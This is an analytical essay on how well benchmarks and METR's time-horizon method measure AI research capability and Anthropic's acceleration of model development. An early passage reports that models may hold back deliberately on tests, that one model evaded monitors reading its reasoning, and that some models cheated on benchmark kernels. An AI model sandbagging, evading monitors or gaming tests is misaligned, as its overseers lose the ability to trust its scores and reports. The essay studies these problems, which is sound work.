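The software and instructions around a model can limit its performance. On HPCAgent-Bench, agents that could not check their score before submitting wrote code that ran 0.88 times as fast as code from agents that could check and resubmit freely. Presenting the same kernels as issues in a software project cut the speed-ups of one model, Kimi-K2.7, by 22%, though the effect across all three models was within the noise. Budanaz and colleagues looked for such effects by changing one part of the set-up at a time. Only 6 of their 48 comparisons showed a significant change in speed, but the comparisons could have missed modest changes.

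Tight budgets also lower scores. Zhang and colleagues gave each model five separate attempts at a kernel, with no chance to test and revise. Their average of 0.88 is therefore weak evidence of what an agent could achieve with a day to improve its code.

Factors other than ability can lower a score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% on Accelerate Bench, but three of its 32 runs counted as failures because the provider's safety system stopped them. It scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

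A model might also recognise a test and hold back on purpose, for example if it expects a high score to bring restrictions. METR looked for this in GPT-5 by using AI to review the model's reasoning, and judged it unlikely. This check works only if the written reasoning is honest, which may be becoming a less safe assumption. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra also has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. If it recognised some of the tracker's scenarios as tests, it may cheat more often in real work.

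### How much of the progress survives

Most of the progress in speeding up code holds up under stricter checks, though many of the speedups are smaller. *KernelBench* (2025) reports that in the first evaluation, in early 2025, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 beat it on 53% of tasks, with a faster baseline and hidden tests. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the newer one is the best of five attempts on a different GPU, but the stricter conditions make a high score harder to get.

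GPT-5.5's average of 0.88 also makes its kernels look less useful than they are, because a user can keep PyTorch's version wherever the new kernel is slower. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on KernelBench's chains of several operations with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware units by default. Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter checks, drawn from all seven models they tested. Both inspectors flagged the same six, and people confirmed four of them as cheats. The inspectors may have missed others, but widespread cheating is unlikely.

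The results on software projects are similar. Chen and colleagues examined the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference solutions had remained valid on every machine. On 449 of them, at least one of ten public submissions beat the original code, and on 384 at least one matched or beat the expert's solution. Taking the best of ten favours the agents, and luck may explain some narrow wins over the experts. But luck can't plausibly explain why nearly every program got faster, since the experts' solutions on these benchmarks typically cut running time by more than 50% and repeated measurements varied by only a few percentage points.

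Luck can't explain the 4.40-fold average on SOL-ExecBench either, although a gap in the tests could still inflate it. Infrathon and Accelerate Bench already score agents on private tests, so there is less reason to suspect that their results are inflated.

Small gains from training experiments deserve the most suspicion, because they are often no larger than the difference between two runs with different random seeds. On InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain shrank by more than half under a stricter count. Agents' claims to have found new methods are based mostly on such experiments, so they hold up less well under scrutiny than agents' kernel speedups do.

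## Why results are hard to compare over time

Comparing two agents requires only fair scores on the same test. Measuring a trend over several years also requires the tasks, the equipment and the people who set the human standard to stay the same while the models change, and on AI R&D tasks none of these has stayed the same for long.

### Tests that models outgrow

Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both score 0% or both score 100%, even if one is far more capable. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time between those extremes, so a single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show whether progress is speeding up.

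Scores can make steady progress look like a slowdown even before they reach the maximum. Suppose the first model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. The next three get 80, 90 and 95, so the gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5.

In February 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, so they no longer helped to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. On some of these tests, such as the kernel task, scores could still rise, but there was no higher human result to compare them with.

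Anthropic turned mainly to a survey of its own staff. A survey can't saturate like a benchmark, but it is hard to repeat in the same way because different people answer, and the job they have in mind changes as AI takes over parts of it. The company has since added estimates of how much of its research Claude leads, and an index of benchmark results called AECI. An index can remain useful longer than a single test because its makers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. METR measured Anthropic's recent acceleration on this index, but cited no decisive evidence for its view that AI had caused much of it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can check only part of the case because METR's assessment contains redactions.

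### Changes around the model

A score describes a model together with its software, budget and hardware. METR measured the effect of the software when it moved its tests from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both systems and calculated a time horizon for each.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
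|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently in Vivaria and Inspect, so random variation between runs may explain much of the difference for the other models. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's when measured with Vivaria and 2.1 times as long with Inspect. On the larger set of tasks that METR adopted next, the two systems gave very similar results for the three models it tested.

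Newer models can use tools that older software lacks, so keeping the software fixed would increasingly hold them back. METR therefore tries each new model on a few practice tasks and picks suitable software before the main test. This gives a fairer picture of what agents can do at each date, but the trend then includes improvements in software as well as in models.

Budgets also make results hard to compare. METR's runs have token and time limits (a token is a word or piece of a word), and METR checks afterwards whether each model had enough tokens. Suppose an older agent stops improving after a million tokens, while a newer one keeps improving until ten million. A test that stops at ten million tokens will show a larger gap between them than one that stops at a million. Both measurements are correct, but they give different rates of progress. Fixing the budget in dollars would not solve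 the problem, because falling prices let the same sum buy more tokens each year.

GPU budgets matter more on AI R&D tasks than on most software tests because the agent has to run experiments. If a new processor trains a model twice as fast, an agent can run twice as many trials in ten GPU-hours and will probably score higher even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Reporting results as a multiple of the starting code's speed does not remove this effect, since new hardware rarely speeds up the starting code and the improved code equally. Anthropic had to repeat its training test on one fixed configuration for this reason.

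Test builders also change the tasks themselves, often with good reason. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. It removed or revised tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or agents could cheat too easily. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

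Rerunning old models on new tasks makes results easier to compare, but METR did this for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. It skipped models that were well behind the best at their release, since they would hardly affect the trend. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some would have needed heavily modified software, so the start of a long trend often comes from a test that nobody can repeat.

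### Human standards change too

Many benchmarks compare agents with human experts, but experts are a fixed standard only if their speed stays the same. AI assistance now changes that speed within months. In a pilot experiment, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 on the same fine-tuning script. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

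If a benchmark had measured tasks in hours of work by an expert using current AI, an eight-hour task would have become a 4.4-hour task once the experts switched models. An agent that could just manage it would seem to have lost almost half its ability. Benchmark builders can avoid this by timing people without AI, as TasteVal partly did. An hour of unaided work is a steadier unit, but fewer and fewer experts work that way, and those who do may be out of practice. It is also less useful to a company choosing between an agent and an employee who already uses AI.

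The choice of people also matters, since METR's own engineers and its contractors worked at very different speeds. METR's time estimates are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. METR thinks a professional would probably need less time for similar work in their day-to-day job.

Good human baselines become very expensive as tasks get longer. The original time-horizon study by Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts at the longer kinds of task, only 286 succeeded. Suppose a new task takes an expert four working weeks, or 160 hours, at $100 an hour, and half the attempts fail after the same amount of work. Getting three successful times would take about six attempts and cost $96,000. A set of 30 such tasks would cost almost $2.9 million, not including the cost of building them.

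METR has so far mostly estimated, rather than measured, how long people take to complete long tasks. In its January 2026 suite, it had usable human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

### A scale in human hours

The time horizon is the main attempt to build a scale that outlasts individual tests. METR combined RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of very short software tasks. HCAST's software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, it can replace easy tasks with hard ones and keep the same unit.

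METR first times several people on a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person. Each agent then attempts every task several times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that links the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time people need for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is 1/2.

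Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between half an hour and eight hours is two hours, because two hours is four times one and a quarter of the other. The curve through both results has $h = 2$ hours and $\beta = 1$, and it gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
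| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If an agent released eight months later has a 50% horizon of eight hours, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four months. Real fits use a couple of hundred tasks, and METR gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones.

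A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas a curve that treats attempts as independent predicts about 60%.

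### The trend and its revisions

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR published a revised version with 228 tasks instead of 170. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in their November revision.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
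|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

In the January version, the result depends heavily on the starting date. November's figure suggests another acceleration when compared with January's figure for models since 2023, but a slowdown when compared with the one for models since 2024. Neither comparison is safe, because the tasks changed too. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, although the two sets of models mostly overlapped. METR believes the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new suite therefore measures something slightly different from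 the old one, though METR still considers it better.

These differences can shift a forecast by about a year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of one working month (167 hours). AI agents would reach that horizon in spring 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or in spring 2028 if it is seven months.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings, which is about a year of progress at the latest rate or two years at the original one. A lead author on METR's study wrote in January 2026 that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The January suite raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes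 and narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score. Still, METR's author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous one.

METR (2026) reported in February that the larger suite was nearly saturated too, and has warned since May that the suite's measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this forecast already looked much too low, but the suite could not have confirmed that, because 24 hours was beyond its range.

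### Few long tasks

Critics often complain that too few tasks determine the results. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. In the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors conceded that estimating a time horizon takes a lot of data, and said that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that gave acceptable error bars because good tasks are expensive.

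A handful of AI R&D tasks from RE-Bench accounted for a large part of Claude Opus 4.6's jump in general software ability, one of the best-known such jumps. METR has published about 15% of the tasks in its suite, including the five from RE-Bench. Without the published tasks, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one RE-Bench task and succeeded on only 25 to 50% of its attempts at three others. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of these four and 86% of the time on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR considers the results genuine because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at speeding up code.

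METR's main defence is that the trend can be sound even if individual horizons are not. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so moderate errors in each model's horizon hardly change the slope. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this defence. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times show, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either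 direction.

Errors that grow with task length can distort the trend more. Suppose the best horizon really rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If METR gives the hardest tasks to unusually fast people, it might record the 16-hour tasks as 8-hour ones, and the measured doubling time would be 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. A METR author passes on a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so systematic mistakes in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration in progress in 2025.

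### A narrow range of work

METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The horizon is much shorter for some other kinds of work. In a follow-up, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A METR author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

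METR replies that the rate of growth seems to carry over to other kinds of tasks better than the level of performance does. It found similar exponential trends in several other fields. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks in METR's own suite on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace, with no plateau.

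This reply is reasonable for tasks of the kind METR tried, though Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could detect only large differences in the trend. The time a task takes humans also does not always predict how hard it is for AI. OpenAI found no link between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success on them, although price should roughly follow the hours of work. METR's author does not know why. A time horizon means little for tasks where human time is such a poor predictor of difficulty for AI.

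### Sensitivity to the curve

Near the upper end of a task suite, the fitted time horizon can fall even when an agent's results improve. METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so the few that Opus 4.6 did fail had forced a shallower curve, which crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply through the long tasks, where the agent was struggling.

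METR tried other reasonable choices and estimated their effects:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| A different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10–15% lower for recent models |

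METR also found a mistake in its fitting method that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too long, and corrected it in March 2026. In response to the broader criticism, METR says that reasonable curves usually stay inside the published confidence intervals and that the choice of tasks matters more. This is true, but most of the alternative curves lower the newest horizons. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, or nearly two months of progress at the latest rate. That hardly affects a trend over several years, but it can determine whether one new model looks like a sudden jump.

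Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed steadily again. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though each is a tenfold increase. Dropping the assumption mostly changes the estimates for older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no guarantee that tasks longer than 30 hours will follow the same line.

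### Do other scales agree?

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that is not measured in human hours. The method uses the pattern of successes and failures to rank the models by ability and the tasks by difficulty. When rescaled to fit METR's chart, the ability scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how models compare with one another than of how many hours of work they can do. Both sets of numbers come from the same tasks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lewis's objection to treating distances on such scales as real amounts of ability also applies to both.

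WeirdML provides a more independent check. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing working code, and people have used it to build a separate time-horizon scale. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI progress for a recent acceleration and found it in all but version 2 of WeirdML. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

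Progress on WeirdML has not sped up, and Epoch AI suggests this is because models work on it without external tools, while recent training has concentrated on models that use them. That would make the acceleration real but narrower than it appears in METR's chart. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. If ability doubled every seven months, that year would contain fewer than two doublings, which is very little evidence for the earlier rate. The WeirdML results therefore neither confirm nor rule out the acceleration.

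Figures from inside companies disagree with the benchmark trend more sharply. Naam calculated that benchmark results implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. However, the 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement, so it includes the uncertainty of both scales.

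One possible objection Naam lists is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. This could greatly affect horizons measured at 80% reliability. If 15% of the tasks at a given length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would fall short. Benchmark builders normally remove such tasks, but real work includes them, so the benchmark and company horizons could differ widely even if both were measured correctly. A fixed share of impossible tasks would not by itself explain why the companies' horizons also grow more slowly, but a share close to the 20% failure rate that the measure allows could hide improvement.

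## Whether skill at these tasks speeds up AI development as a whole

A faster kernel speeds up AI development only if training runs spend much of their time in it, and faster training runs help only if researchers were waiting for them. Some of the gain is lost at every step between a test task and a better model. In November 2026, after its staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR published an outside estimate of how much of the gain is left after all these steps.

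### From one faster step to the whole

Sceptics use Amdahl's law to argue that a few tasks that are hard to speed up will hold back AI development. The law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If half of a 100-hour job becomes ten times as fast, that half takes 5 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the whole job takes 55 hours and is 1.8 times as fast. Making the faster half instantaneous would only raise this to 2. If AI instead made 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job would be 3.6 times as fast. Past a certain point, speeding up more of the work helps far more than speeding up the same part again.

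A large speedup in one kernel can shorten training only slightly. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a kernel used in training the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved no more than that. A 1% cut saves less than a day on a three-month run, but it is still worthwhile because the run occupies thousands of expensive processors.

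The law assumes a fixed mix of work, but people usually do more of whatever has become quicker. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. However, those extra experiments all need GPUs.

### Whether computing power for experiments is the limit

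Faster researchers are little use to a company whose GPUs are already fully booked. How much this matters depends on how far good research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is zero if one input can't replace the other at all and rises as replacing it gets easier. If labour and computing power matter equally, a standard formula for progress is

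$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \quad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing power for experiments, both as multiples of their earlier levels. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $\sqrt{LC}$. The table shows how much progress speeds up if AI makes researchers ten times as fast and computing power stays the same.

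| How well labour can replace computing power | $\sigma$ | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1.0× |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.8× |
| Moderately | 1 | 3.2× |
| Perfectly | Unlimited | 5.5× |

The second row gives the same result as Amdahl's law for half the work, because the two formulas are the same at $\sigma = 0.5$. People who think experiments are the bottleneck expect the first two rows to be the most accurate, because an idea is of little use until somebody has tested it, and many ideas work in a small model but not in a large one.

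The case for the lower rows is that skilled researchers get more out of every GPU-hour. They catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and choose more informative experiments. Agents are good at some of this. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much GPU time as the experts' best attempts. Agents can also help by writing faster kernels, since a kernel that runs twice as fast lets the same GPUs run more experiments. So although the GPU shortage limits what skill at AI R&D tasks can achieve, that skill can also ease the shortage.

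Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, with software progress proportional to $L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$. That is close to the third row. No public data settle the matter. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

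### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from faster progress to faster researchers, starting with the assumption that AI has doubled the overall pace at which a company's models improve. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. Doubling the pace means four units instead of two, and if training compute still supplies one, algorithms have to supply three, three times as many as before. If algorithms had been supplying two thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3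 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, as in the third row of the table, and that only labour has sped up. Algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to grow by the square:

$$2^2 = 4 \quad \text{to} \quad 3^2 = 9$$

Researchers would therefore have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, the same calculation gives 3.5 to 7.4 times. Cotra thinks the figure today may be nearer 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the rest of the world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

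The square depends heavily on how well labour can replace computing power. If it did so only poorly, with $\sigma$ at 0.5, algorithmic progress could never more than double however fast the researchers became, so the 3-fold case would be impossible without more GPUs. If overall progress did double, either computing power would be less of a bottleneck than this value implies, or the company would also have greatly increased its computing power for experiments.

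By Amdahl's law, researchers can be 4 times as fast at their old work only if AI has sped up tasks that used to fill at least 75% of their hours. For them to be 10 times as fast, those tasks must have filled at least 90%.

### Two trials with working developers

The most direct way to measure such a speed-up is to let people use AI on some tasks and not on others. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI was making them faster (METR, 2025).

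Also in early 2025, the best agent on RE-Bench nearly matched a professional's day of work. Strong results on AI R&D tasks therefore coincided with a slowdown on real projects, where the developers knew the code well and cared about more than whether it passed tests.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

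METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who gain most from AI increasingly refused to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Other developers ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took.

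For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, three take 1 hour each and the other seven take 9 hours each, so all ten take 66 hours instead of 100, a saving of 34%. If the developer leaves out the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. But neither trial gives a good estimate of how AI affects the speed of work at AI companies in late 2026, because the models in the trials are far older and open-source maintenance is a different job from AI development.

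### Code and research inside Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies in a note that METR (2026) published in July. He assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, that AI does nothing for the other half, and that a line of code is as useful as before. With code and other work equally important, research output rises by

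$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The result changes surprisingly little with how easily code and other work can replace each other. If they can't easily do so, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got faster, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. That would have freed enough time to raise their total output about 2.75-fold. If the two kinds of work replace each other easily, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the extra code. Total output would again rise a little under threefold.

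Kwa's argument assumes that the new code is as useful as the old code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces eight times the code to 4.4 times, and the gain in output falls to 2.1 times. If half of the remaining code hardly helps the research and is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the gain falls to about 1.5 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

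With Greenblatt's weights and no extra computing power, that 2.8-fold gain would make algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, an eightfold rise in code would therefore make models improve 1.4 times as fast, assuming every line of code is useful.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. If the work used to fill 26% of researchers' hours and now took none, then by Amdahl's law they would be only 1.35 times as fast. To be 4 times as fast overall, they would also have to do the remaining 74% about 3 times as fast. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measures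 the work it does now, some of which nobody would have attempted without AI.

Staff give much higher figures for their own speed-up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, mentioned a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it was unclear what this meant. One plain reading is that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI systems if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour. Greenblatt writes there that he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed this. By October, staff in informal Slack polls estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right after a trial in which developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

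### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study avoids most of these difficulties by measuring how fast the models improve rather than how fast people work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves and had not asked to.

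Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

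The interval understates the real uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Gregory Lewis's objection to benchmark scales, which is that scores alone don't determine the distances between models.

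When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

These differences grow when we work backward to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. The table uses Cotra's method, on the assumption that algorithms supply half of all progress. The calculation attributes all of the acceleration to AI and doesn't account for easy ideas gradually running out.

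| Estimate of the acceleration | Where it comes from | Implied speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.4× |
| 1.4× | Models from all developers | 3.2× |
| 1.9× | METR's main analysis | 7.8× |
| 2.9× | Highest of the alternatives | 23× |

Cotra notes that her figure of about 10 agrees surprisingly well with the staff's 12. Because the range runs from 1.4 to 23, this agreement does not strongly support either number.

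METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though that figure is a subjective guess. The AI Futures Project gets its figure of 1.7 for AI alone by applying the 80% share to a doubling ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and Brinsa reports that one of them named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

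AI was mostly helping people at this point. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that it had relied on this material, but not what the material showed. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make the study harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying that competitors could use the information to speed up their own research.

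That is a plausible reason, but it leaves the public case much weaker than METR's conclusion. A reader who has only the benchmark analysis can't rule out an acceleration as small as 1.1 and can't check the 80%, so accepting METR's figure depends largely on trusting METR.

There are reasons to trust METR's findings. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, kept control of its conclusions, and disclosed several awkward facts. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also warns that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

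Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress could help the company both sell shares and argue for a slowdown.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

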